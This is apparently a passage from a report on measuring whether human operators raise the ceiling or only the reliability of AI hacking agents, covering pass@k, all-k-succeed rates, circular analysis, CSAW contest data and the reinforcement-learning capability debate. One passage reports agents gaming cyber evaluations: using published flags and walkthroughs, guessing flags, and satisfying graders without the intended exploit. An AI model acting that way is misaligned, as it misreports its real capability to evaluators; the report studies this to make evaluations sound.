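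*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, much as milestones do. Such methods estimate the chance of a rare piece of text, not of a long intrusion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes the whole field as in its infancy. For hacking agents, nothing yet seems to be a proven replacement for running complete attempts with large budgets.

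Milestones are still used, though. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what a record of failures at every milestone implies about a long campaign. They considered an agent that had failed ten times at each of a task's four milestones, and asked how many tries it could have before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

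Whether an agent can be said never to compromise a target depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. If every failure returns the agent to the start, the record covers at least 169 tries, counting each try at a single milestone separately. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record covers only 10. The first case applies here because each attempt, as defined in this report, starts afresh. A real attacker who keeps a foothold on a network after a failure is closer to the second case, and can be more dangerous than the test results suggest.

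Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that there is no other route to the goal, and that the agent does no better at any point in a real campaign than it did from the tester's prepared starting points. The first assumption failed in the 2024 tests.

### Whether any success rate is exactly zero

A more basic objection to the idea of a ceiling is that a language model has some chance of producing almost any text, including the exact commands that would compromise a given target, because it picks each token at random from many options, some of them very unlikely. If p is never zero, operators can only improve reliability and never raise the ceiling.

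Taken literally, the objection is slightly too broad, because an agent's success rate can be exactly zero. Testers often set a model to discard its least likely tokens, which gives some texts a probability of zero. A successful sequence of commands may be too long for the budget. And no text will get an agent into a machine that has no connection to the network. But the objection holds for many targets. For example, an agent that makes one guess at a random password of 20 lower-case letters has a nonzero success rate of about 5 in 10^29.

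The objection matters less than it seems to, because no attacker could make enough attempts to benefit from the rate in that example. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that as k grows without limit, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over a set of tasks, approaches the share of tasks with p above zero. If p is above zero for every task, that share is 100% for every model, strong or weak. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k to 32 because, with a very large k, even flawed reasoning can reach the right answer by chance.

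A ceiling is more useful when it is defined for a particular model, set of tools, number of attempts and budget per attempt. A target is then above the ceiling if the agent would probably fail on it under those conditions, even if p is not zero. The tester sets a threshold for p and counts the operator's gain as ceiling-raising on targets where p is below the threshold, and as reliability-raising on the rest. The two parts still add up to the average gain.

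The threshold should reflect how many attempts an attacker could make. Suppose the attacker can make ten, and the tester calls a target out of reach if the chance of at least one success in those ten is below 5%. Then p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, must be below about 0.005, and the tester would need 585 straight failures to establish that with 95% confidence. If the tester accepts a chance below 50%, 44 straight failures are enough, so ten failures are too few for either claim.

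*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* draws the line differently, counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky successes. Under this rule, an agent with a 0.3 chance of success per attempt would fail to qualify slightly more than half the time. If it did not qualify, an operator who then made it succeed every time would appear to have raised the ceiling, even though the agent could already succeed without help.

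Because the answer depends so much on these choices, a tester who reports that an agent never compromises a target should give all the conditions, including the tools, which matter as much as the numbers. METR (2024) advises testers to use the best-performing version of the model and its scaffolding, because a badly equipped agent's failures may be little evidence of what the model can do. For example, a tester might report that a named model, with listed tools and no operator, failed all five attempts on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, giving a 95% upper bound of 0.45 on its success rate.

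## Comparing success target by target

To separate an operator's ceiling-raising and reliability-raising contributions, a tester can run the agent several times on every target both with and without the operator, group the targets by how the agent did alone, and add up the gain in each group. With few attempts per target, however, this method tends to misattribute to the operator the ability to compromise targets that the agent could already compromise alone.

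### The procedure

1. Choose the targets, the success condition and the budget per attempt before running anything.
2. Run the agent several times on every target, both alone and with the operator.
3. Class each target by its agent-alone record: the agent never succeeded, sometimes succeeded or always succeeded.
4. For each target, subtract the agent-alone success rate from the assisted success rate.
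5. Add up the differences within each class and divide by the total number of targets.

The figure for the "never" class estimates the ceiling-raising contribution, and the figures for the other two classes together estimate the reliability-raising contribution.

The number of targets in each class limits what the tester can find. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times on 32 test points. The model always passed 15 of them, sometimes passed 16 and never passed 1. An operator helping that model could hardly have raised its ceiling on those tests, because the model had already passed all but one of the points at least once.

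Harder tests give a different mix. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed tests of coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that the agent loads as needed. The data covered 1,421 agent-task pairs, with at most three runs per condition. Without skills, the agents failed every run in 823 pairs, passed every run in 259, and passed some runs but failed others in 339.

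Skills could not lower the score in the 823 pairings with no successes or raise it in the 259 with perfect scores, so chance errors don't cancel out within either of these classes. If an agent fails every attempt on a target through bad luck, the error can only make the operator look better.

### The 2025 CSAW competition

Results from a hacking competition show how the procedure works and how easily it can mislead. Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW), a student-run event, includes a contest for people using language models. In the main 2025 contest, teams of up to three had ten days to attempt 16 capture-the-flag challenges. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* groups the results by how each team worked. Two teams used autonomous agents, which people could start, stop and watch but not help. Three "hybrid" teams shared the work between people and agents.

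The agent teams solved 5.5 challenges on average and the hybrid teams 7.7. Between them, the two agent teams solved 8 of the 16 challenges.

| Challenges | Agent teams, average solves | Hybrid teams, average solves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that no agent team solved | 0 | 2.33 | +2.33 |
| 8 that an agent team solved | 5.50 | 5.33 | −0.17 |
| **All 16** | **5.50** | **7.67** | **+2.17** |

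Dividing by 16 gives a ceiling-raising contribution of about 0.15 and a reliability-raising contribution of about −0.01. A naive reading is that the people in the hybrid teams made new challenges solvable but did not make the agents more reliable on the rest.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* suggests that targeted human guidance may help with unfamiliar programs, which is a plausible explanation for this result. Of the five challenges that the hybrid teams solved and the agent teams did not, three involved reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The agent teams solved none of the reverse-engineering challenges, while the hybrid teams succeeded in 4 of their 9 chances.

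But two failures are very little evidence that an agent can't solve a challenge. With no successes in two attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.78. A typical agent team might solve some of the eight "never" challenges more than half the time.

A tester can estimate how much luck could contribute by relabelling the teams. There are ten ways to choose two of the five teams as the "agent teams". Averaged over all ten, the gain on challenges that neither "agent team" solved is 1.6. If the two kinds of team were equally good, the labels would be arbitrary, and this method would still produce, on average, about two thirds of the observed gain of 2.33.

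The overall gap is also uncertain. The agent teams solved 5 and 6 challenges, and the hybrid teams solved 5, 9 and 9. There are ten ways to label three of these five teams as hybrid. In three of them, including the real one, the hybrid teams lead by at least as much as they did in the contest.

The teams chose how to work, so adding more teams would not fix the comparison. People who can build a system that combines agents with human help may also be better hackers. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* warns that the choice probably reflects experience and engineering skill, so the gap doesn't show the effect of autonomy alone. The 17 teams whose members chatted with a model and ran the tools themselves solved 2.7 challenges on average, about half as many as the agent teams, even though people were more involved. That is hard to explain unless the teams or their software differed in other ways.

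Each team also assembled its own system, so the hybrid and autonomous groups differed in their agents as well as in whether a person could step in. Teams could change how they worked from one challenge to the next, so a hybrid team may have solved a given challenge without human help.

The comparison includes only the 22 of 38 participating teams that had at least one valid solve. It would have left out any agent team that solved nothing, which would raise the average for the remaining agent teams.

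The solve counts also don't give per-attempt success rates. They record only whether a team found the flag within ten days, whether it tried once or fifty times. If the agent teams retried often, their failures are stronger evidence than two single attempts would be. The competition doesn't establish that people raised the agents' ceiling on the five challenges, but those challenges would be good candidates for a controlled test.

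### Using the same attempts twice

The relabelling produces an apparent gain where none exists because it uses the same results to class the challenges and to measure the gain. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers group brain cells by their activity before a treatment, then find that the quiet cells became more active and the active cells became quieter. Random noise alone can produce the same pattern, because some cells were quiet or active only by chance and later moved back towards their usual level.

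The problem also arises in randomised trials. Abadie, Chingos and West (2018), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, showed that grouping people by how well they are expected to do without help can produce substantial bias. Testers who sort targets by an agent's unaided record run a similar risk.

The ten-target example shows the size of the error for Operator A, whose true ceiling-raising contribution is zero. Suppose a tester runs the agent alone three times on each target and puts a target in the "never" class if all three attempts fail. A target with success rate p has a (1 − p)³ chance of being put in that class.

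If the tester reuses those three attempts to measure the gain, the agent-alone rate on every such target is 0, so the measured gain averages q. If the tester makes new agent-alone attempts, they succeed at the usual rate p, and the measured gain averages q − p. Multiplying each figure by the chance of three failures gives the expected gain counted in the wrong class.

| Target | p | q | Chance of three failures | Misplaced gain, same attempts | Misplaced gain, separate attempts |
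|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.0080 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.064 | 0.0576 | 0.0192 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.1125 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.2401 | 0.1372 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.2560 | 0.1536 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.729 | 0.2916 | 0.2187 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.9668** | **0.5804** |

Operator A's total gain over the ten targets is 2.0. If the same attempts are used twice, an expected 0.9668 of that gain, or about 48%, falls in the "never" class. A tester would then conclude that about half of Operator A's help was ceiling-raising, although none of it was. With separate attempts, the expected share drops to 29% (0.5804 of 2.0).

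The difference between the two, about 19% of the gain, comes from successes that the agent would have had without Operator A. The tester credits them to the operator because the agent happened to fail three times. The remaining 29% is a real improvement on targets that the tester misclassified.

If the operator does nothing, q equals p on every target and the true gain is zero. A tester who uses the same three attempts twice should still expect a gain of about 0.39 in the "never" class and an equal loss across the other two. The operator would seem to help the agent succeed on new targets while making it less reliable on those where it had already succeeded. The CSAW table has the same pattern, with a gain on the unsolved challenges and a small loss on the rest.

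### The same bias in real tests

Zhang and Long found the same effect in reverse among the agents that did well alone. In pairings that scored at least 0.8 without skills, adding the skills seemed to lower the score by 16.1 percentage points. On runs they had not used for the selection, the drop was only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. Most of the apparent harm came from selecting agents that had been lucky without skills.

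Zhang and Long also tested rules for deciding when an agent should load its skills. Three rules seemed to improve scores by 2 to 3 points when they judged them on the runs that had informed the decisions. After they shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the same rules seemed to gain 4.5 to 6.5 points. None gave a statistically significant improvement on the held-back runs. A tester studying operators can use the same check by shuffling the labels "alone" and "assisted" within each target, repeating the whole procedure many times and seeing how much ceiling-raising help appears.

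More attempts can also show that an apparent ceiling was only bad luck. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards correct answers. Yang checked 121 cases in which the trained model had solved a physics problem and the original had given eight wrong answers. With 56 more tries on each problem, the original model solved 87 of them. Another 22 differences disappeared when Yang generated the answers again, 9 were differences in the form of the answer, and 3 held up as real differences in physics.

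Even 128 failures can be too few to show that a model can't solve a task. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) made a similar comparison between image generators. The original model failed all 128 tries on each of 20 prompts that the trained model could solve, but with 1,024 tries it solved 10 of them. Neither experiment involved hacking or an operator, but a tester would make the same comparison between a version that succeeded and one that had only failed, and would need to know whether the second would ever have succeeded.

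Selecting targets by the operator's successes causes a related error. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that one trained model had solved and two others had not. The model's accuracy on them was 9.4% with 16 tries per problem but 3.6% with 256. Similarly, a tester who selects the targets that were breached only with an operator's help, then reports the success rate from those same attempts, will overstate how reliable that help is.

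As a partial correction, Yang's method counts the problems that only the trained model solves, then subtracts the original model's score on problems the trained model always gets wrong. The subtraction matters because it was common for each model to solve problems the other missed. In 5,400 comparisons at one budget, the trained model alone solved the problem 392 times and the original alone 457 times.

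If both conditions have the same number of attempts, the subtraction removes the false gain, on average, for an operator who does nothing. It removes little of the false gain for an operator who improves reliability. With three attempts per condition, it would lower the share of Operator A's gain that looks ceiling-raising from 48% to only 46%. Operator A makes the agent succeed more often, so the assisted agent rarely fails all three attempts on a target that the agent can compromise, which leaves little to subtract.

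### Separate attempts, and more of them

Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend using different data to form the groups and to measure the effect. For a hacking agent, this means using one set of agent-alone attempts to group the targets and another to measure p. All the assisted attempts can be used to measure q, because they aren't used to group the targets.

Using separate attempts prevents double counting, but the tester still needs enough attempts to classify the targets correctly. For Operator A, the share of the gain in the "never" class falls as follows.

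| Agent-alone attempts used for classing | Same attempts used for measuring | Separate attempts for measuring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 29% |
| 5 | 28% | 18% |
| 10 | 11% | 7% |
| 30 | 1% | 1% |

When ten separate attempts are used to class each target, nearly all of the remaining error in this example comes from targets 6 and 7, where the agent alone succeeds 20% and 10% of the time. An agent that succeeds about 1% of the time on many targets would need far more attempts, because it would fail all ten on such a target about 90% of the time.

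If attempts are expensive, the tester can rotate them. With ten agent-alone attempts per target, the tester classes the target by nine and measures p with the tenth, repeats this until each attempt has been used to measure p once, and averages the results. This puts about 9% of Operator A's gain in the wrong class, compared with 11% when the tester uses all ten attempts for both classing and measuring. Rotation works badly with very few attempts. With three, the tester has only two for classing the target each time, and 39% of the gain ends up in the wrong class.

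The tester also needs enough measuring attempts to estimate the gain. With three attempts per condition on each of the ten targets, the standard error of Operator A's average gain of 0.20 is about 0.08, and with ten it is about 0.05. Assisted attempts will probably be the main expense, since ten per target means 100 sessions with a person.

Differences on single targets remain very noisy. If both success rates are near one half, three attempts per condition give a standard error of about 0.4 on one target, so the tester should report totals for each class and not a ranking of individual targets. (Models that pool information across targets can reduce the noise, but they add assumptions.)

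Small gains take many more runs to detect than large ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that if an agent's overall score has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across runs, a tester needs 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably and 36 to detect a 1-point one.

### An undecided class

A fourth class, "undecided", lets a tester avoid calling a target impossible after only three failures. It holds targets with no successes and too few attempts to rule out a success rate that would matter to an attacker. The tester moves a target to "never" only after enough failures to meet a threshold chosen in advance.

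With three classing attempts in the ten-target example, every target without a success would be undecided. A tester who uses separate measuring attempts would then expect to report 71% of Operator A's gain as reliability-raising and 29% as undecided. Operator B helps only on the three targets that the agent never compromises, so the tester would be right to report the whole gain as undecided. In the CSAW table, the 2.33 extra solves would also become undecided, leaving nothing classed as ceiling-raising.

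The tester can then make further attempts on each target only until the first valid success, which is enough to take the target out of the "never" class. Suppose the threshold is 44 straight failures, the looser of the two given earlier for an attacker with ten attempts. Running all ten targets 44 times would take 440 attempts and cost about $37,000 at $85 per attempt. Stopping at the first success takes about 156 attempts on average in the ten-target example and costs about $13,000. Of those 156 attempts, 132 go to the three targets that the agent never compromises.

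Stopping at the first success saves attempts only when classifying targets. A tester who also uses those attempts to estimate p will tend to overestimate it, because every such series ends in a success. The tester should instead estimate p from a number of attempts fixed in advance.

Attempts that run out of budget need similar caution. Yang treats a problem as out of a model's reach only if the model finished all eight tries and got every one wrong. In about two thirds of the cases where only one model solved a problem, the other had left at least one try unfinished. A tester who applies this rule to hacking would classify a target as "undecided" if the agent was still making progress when its attempts ended.

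### Fresh attempts and equal budgets

To keep attempts independent, the tester has to reset the target and clear the agent's memory after each one. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested agents that build up memory across tasks. Memory made results vary more from run to run in 17 of 24 comparisons, because early luck affected what the agents remembered and therefore what they did later. If such an agent fails ten times, all ten failures might result from one bad lesson it learned early on.

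A tester cannot clear an operator's memory between attempts. A person who has helped an agent into a target once knows the way in and can tell the agent on the second attempt. The measured q would then rise from one attempt to the next, and the tester would mistake the person's memory for skill.

The best solution is for each operator to see each target only once. Ten assisted attempts per target then require ten operators, each of whom can work through all the targets. The result is the operators' average contribution, and they need to be reasonably similar for that average to mean much. Operators may also improve with practice, so the tester should vary the order of targets between them.

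An operator's help can easily make the two budgets unequal. If the agent gets another 20 turns whenever an operator steps in, the comparison mixes the effect of the advice with that of a longer attempt. The tester also has to decide in advance whether the clock runs while the operator is thinking. Stopping it gives the pair more total time, while letting it run leaves the agent less time to act. Either choice can be reasonable if the tester reports it along with the operator's working time.

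The agents in the agent-alone condition also have to work without help. In the tests that Zhang and Long reanalysed, one software framework often gave its agents 48 built-in skills. These appeared in 4 of the 6 "no-skill" runs whose instructions the maintainers extracted, so those agents had help even though they had no skills written for the task.

### Checking that successes are valid

A target leaves the "never" class after a single success, so one false success can change the result considerably. Suppose the agent finds the answer to target 8 on a public website during one of its classing attempts. Target 8 would then move to the "sometimes" class. It accounts for 0.8 of Operator B's total gain of 2.0, so a tester who missed the error would report 40% of that gain as reliability-raising, when all of it was ceiling-raising.

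In late 2025, CAISI searched its own test records for agents that had succeeded in unintended ways. On the Cybench challenges, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used flags or walkthroughs published online in three cases, and the older o3 had done so in one. Agents had also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. On another benchmark, several models produced the effect that the grading software checked for without exploiting the intended weakness.

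Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's tests, but attempts were common. Every model it checked for flag guessing had tried it on at least one Cybench task, always without success. AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated the results. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cases, and recommends using AI tools to search all the records. When classing an operator's contribution as ceiling-raising or reliability-raising, the tester can concentrate on targets where the agent succeeded alone only once or twice, because a false success matters most there.

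The assisted attempts need the same scrutiny, since a person can also look up a walkthrough or may remember the challenge from an earlier competition. The CSAW organisers supplied the correct flags with the challenges so that teams could verify their answers, then checked whether each submitted flag followed from the recorded work. They rejected six submissions in 2025. In one rejected pattern, the intermediate steps were sensible but the final script printed a ready-made flag. In another, a person had typed the main steps of the solution into a supposedly autonomous run. If accepted, such a run would have counted as an agent-alone success and could have moved a challenge out of the "never" class.

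An operator may also know success criteria that the agent hasn't been given. Zhang and Long found three tasks in which the skills contained a requirement or definition missing from the task's instructions. Skills raised the average score on those tasks by 74.6 percentage points, compared with 18.7 over the whole set. The three tasks made up 4% of the pairings but contributed 18% of the total improvement. Some of that improvement may have come from useful general advice in the skills, and Zhang and Long didn't rerun the agents with complete instructions to find out. A tester can avoid the problem by giving the agent the full success criteria both with and without an operator, so that the operator gets no credit for passing them on.

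## Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

To sort targets into classes, a tester must decide which ones the agent never compromises. The tester can postpone that decision by using two metrics for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts on a target succeeds, averaged over the targets. The all-k-succeed rate, often written pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, also averaged over the targets.

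If an operator only makes the agent more reliable, the assisted agent's lead in pass@k shrinks towards zero as k grows, because the agent alone eventually succeeds on the same targets. If the operator helps the agent succeed on targets it could never compromise alone, some of the lead remains. This difference is a useful test, but at any practical k, both kinds of help can affect both pass@k and the chance of succeeding every time.

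### Origins in programming and customer service

Pass@k became popular through tests of AI-written programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) took the metric from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and used it on Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python programs. A developer can run automatic tests on a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes, so a single success may be enough. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one try each and 70.2% with a hundred.

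A company that uses an agent for customer service instead needs it to succeed every time, because a customer whose refund goes wrong gains nothing from the agent's other attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed the all-k-succeed rate in *τ-bench*. They tested agents on requests from simulated customers, such as returning an order or changing a flight. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its all-8-succeed rate was only about 25%.

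That 25% is low, but it would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task. GPT-4o must have been close to certain to succeed on some tasks and much less likely to on others. Repeated attempts can therefore show how success varies across tasks, which the average alone can't.

### Estimating both metrics from the same attempts

If a tester knew an agent's success rate p on a target, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k and the all-k-succeed rate would be p^k. In practice the tester has c successes in n attempts. Yao and colleagues give an unbiased estimate for each metric, the first of which comes from Chen and colleagues:

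- Pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- All-k-succeed rate: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The first formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one success, and the second gives the share that include only successes.

For example, in its first results on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Those ten attempts form 45 possible pairs. Both attempts failed in 21 pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. Both succeeded in 3 pairs, so the estimate of the all-2-succeed rate is 3/45, or 0.07.

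A tester who puts the observed success rate straight into the formulas for a known p gets biased estimates. With an observed rate of 0.3, the formulas give 0.51 for pass@k and 0.09 for the all-k-succeed rate. On average, this method makes pass@k too low, as Chen and colleagues showed, and the all-k-succeed rate too high, because chance errors in the observed rate no longer cancel out once the tester raises it to a power.

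The tester also has to calculate each metric separately for each target before averaging. The agent's mean success rate in the ten-target example is 0.34, and an agent with that rate on every target would have a pass@8 of 0.96. The agent's actual pass@8 is 0.63 because it has no chance on three of the targets.

Neither formula works for k above n, so ten attempts per target are too few to estimate pass@64. If all n attempts fail, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to n, even if the agent would have succeeded on the next attempt.

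### The ten-target example again

Operator A improves the agent's chances only on targets the agent sometimes compromises alone, and Operator B improves them only on targets the agent never compromises alone. The table gives both metrics, calculated from the exact success rates.

| k | Pass@k, alone | Pass@k, with A | Pass@k, with B | All k succeed, alone | All k succeed, with A | All k succeed, with B |
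|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

It takes two attempts per target to distinguish the two operators. At k = 8, Operator B has a much larger effect than Operator A on pass@k, while Operator A has a much larger effect on the rate at which all k attempts succeed.

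Still, reliability-raising help can also raise pass@8, and ceiling-raising help can also raise the all-8-succeed rate. Operator A opens no new targets but raises pass@8 by 0.06, mainly because the agent alone often fails to compromise target 7 in eight attempts. Operator B does nothing for targets that the agent could already compromise but raises the all-8-succeed rate by 0.02, because the agent and Operator B together compromise target 8 in all eight attempts about 17% of the time.

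As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of targets on which the success rate is above zero. This share is 0.7 for the agent alone or with Operator A, and 1 with Operator B. The all-k-succeed rate approaches the share of targets on which success is certain, which is 0.2 with Operator A and zero otherwise. At k = 64, the all-k-succeed rate therefore does not reflect most of Operator A's effect, such as raising the success rate on target 4 from 0.5 to 0.9.

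### Whether the curves meet

The test suggested in the table is to plot pass@k against k for the agent alone and for the assisted agent, then check whether the two curves meet. If the agent succeeds on a single target with probability p alone and q with an operator's help, the assisted agent's lead in pass@k is (1 − p)^k − (1 − q)^k. When p and q are both above zero, the lead shrinks towards zero as k grows. When p is zero and q isn't, the lead grows towards 1.

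Operator A's lead falls from 0.20 at k = 1 to 0.06 at k = 8 and is close to zero by k = 64. Operator B's lead rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and stays there. The final 0.30 exceeds Operator B's ceiling-raising contribution of 0.20 because it gives full credit for each target Operator B opened, however often the pair succeeds on it. A tester should report both numbers.

The curves can also show help that doesn't appear in the average success rate. Operator C, who opened two targets but made the agent less reliable on five others, has no lead at k = 1. By k = 8 the lead is about 0.15, and it approaches 0.20 as k grows.

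But a lead can persist at the largest k a tester tries even when p is above zero. Suppose the agent alone had a 1% chance on each of the last three targets. All of Operator B's help would then be reliability-raising, yet the lead at k = 64 would still be about 0.16. The curves can also meet when an operator opens one target and makes another impossible, because the average at large k is unchanged. The tester should also count how many individual targets changed in each direction.

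An agent's success rate also depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies from one try to the next. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A tester who tunes an agent for single attempts may therefore underestimate what it could do by retrying, and overestimate how long an operator's lead over it will last.

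Drawing the assisted curve up to k = 64 for ten targets would take at least 640 sessions with an operator. Comparing the assisted agent's pass@1 with the unassisted agent's pass@k would take fewer operator sessions, but the comparison doesn't work on averages. In the example, the agent alone overtakes the assisted score of 0.54 at k = 4, whichever operator was helping.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

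The best-known use of this comparison is in research on training. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. The original model, called the base model, corresponds to the agent alone, and the trained model corresponds to the assisted agent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

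Training made the model almost certain to solve many problems but reduced its success rate on some others to zero. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made the models more efficient but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, gave a different result. The distilled model stayed well above its base model across the whole curve. An operator who knows things the agent doesn't may be more like that stronger model than like reinforcement learning, so these findings aren't evidence that operators can't raise an agent's ceiling.

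Some of the crossings between the curves may have been noise. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k use the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. Separate error bars at each k can't show that two curves cross. Yang's stricter test requires the trained model to be clearly ahead at one k and clearly behind at a larger one, with the uncertainty calculated for the whole curve at once. Of nine public models tested under their usual token limits, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing nine models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine.

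The token limit alone can change whether a crossing appears. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of them. For one pair of models on the same 1,000 problems, Chen Yang found no crossing with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, a crossing that could have been noise with 16,000, and a statistically supported one with 32,000.

In the physics tests described in the previous section, Shan Yang found that finishing in time accounted for about 82% of the change in scores under tight token limits. On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 0.68 and the base models 0.44, but the base models scored 0.80 when given 64,000 tokens. Similarly, an operator who only helps an agent finish sooner could seem to have raised its ceiling.

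Chen Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two small trained models fell behind their base model at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, and were about 2 percentage points behind at 128 attempts. Two larger trained models showed no clear loss. So some trained models do fall behind their base model when given enough attempts, but the effect is smaller and less general than it appeared in the earlier plots.

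Training also had very different effects on equally hard problems, which a curve averaged over all the problems does not show. The small base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, one of the small models solved the first 105 times and the second never. According to Chen Yang, the losses at large k came from the 2 to 3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer, while many similar problems had become easier.

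Chen Yang's results suggest that testers with a fixed number of attempts do better to use more problems than to make more attempts per problem. In one simulation, the chance of detecting a real loss was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts each, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts each. This is hard to do for hacking tests, since AISI's sets of narrow tasks contain only about 70 each.

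All these experiments used models that answer a question without outside tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that could search a small collection of texts. Its definitions of "capability expansion" and "efficiency improvement" are almost the same as this report's definitions of ceiling-raising and reliability-raising. Its metric, PASS@(k,T), adds a limit T on the number of tool uses per attempt, because some tasks need a longer attempt and not just another one.

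On 100 questions that normally required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, the untrained agent scored slightly higher at k = 1 (0.363 against 0.335), but the trained agent scored higher at k = 64 (0.81 against 0.77). The trained agent solved five questions that the untrained agent failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the untrained agent solved. Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had given the agent new capabilities.

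The evidence for that is thin. If each of the six questions had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that the training hadn't covered, three changed in each direction, which suggests how many can change by chance alone. The experiment also used only one model, with 7 billion parameters. An agent with a 2% chance of answering a question correctly on each try would fail 64 times in a row more than a quarter of the time.

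Zhai and colleagues' explanation also fits poorly with an expansion in the strict sense. They found that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already used occasionally. In all five newly solved questions, the untrained agent had found the first piece of information but hadn't used it properly. If the untrained agent would sometimes have used that information properly, p was already above zero and training raised reliability.

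Most of the evidence suggests that the gains from reinforcement learning come mainly from solving problems more reliably. Shan Yang, for instance, estimated that newly solvable problems never contributed more than 2.1 percentage points across 20 trained models and four sets of problems. This doesn't settle whether operators raise an agent's ceiling, but it shows how easily a token limit or a small number of problems can produce the wrong answer.

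### Lucky guesses

One criticism of pass@k is that it rewards guessing when a model gets enough attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* gives the example of a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers. With 8,192 tries per question, the base model reached a pass@k of 1, which is weak evidence that it understood probability.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Among grade-school math problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer reached by sound reasoning. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

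*Beyond Pass@k* proposes another metric, Cover@τ, which is the share of tasks on which the success rate is at least τ. In the ten-target example it gives these results:

| Threshold τ | Agent alone | With Operator A | With Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

At a low threshold, only Operator B raises Cover@τ, while at a high one Operator A raises it more. Above 0.8 only Operator A raises it, but that is because Operator B never gets a target's success rate above 0.8 in this example. An operator who raised a target's success rate from 0 to 1 would raise Cover@τ at every threshold above zero, so a high threshold doesn't reliably isolate reliability-raising help.

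Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over every threshold from 0 to 1, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 all thresholds count equally, so pass@k is the mean success rate. At k = 8, about a third of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.05, and at k = 64 about 96% does. At large k, pass@k therefore mostly measures whether an agent has any chance of succeeding.

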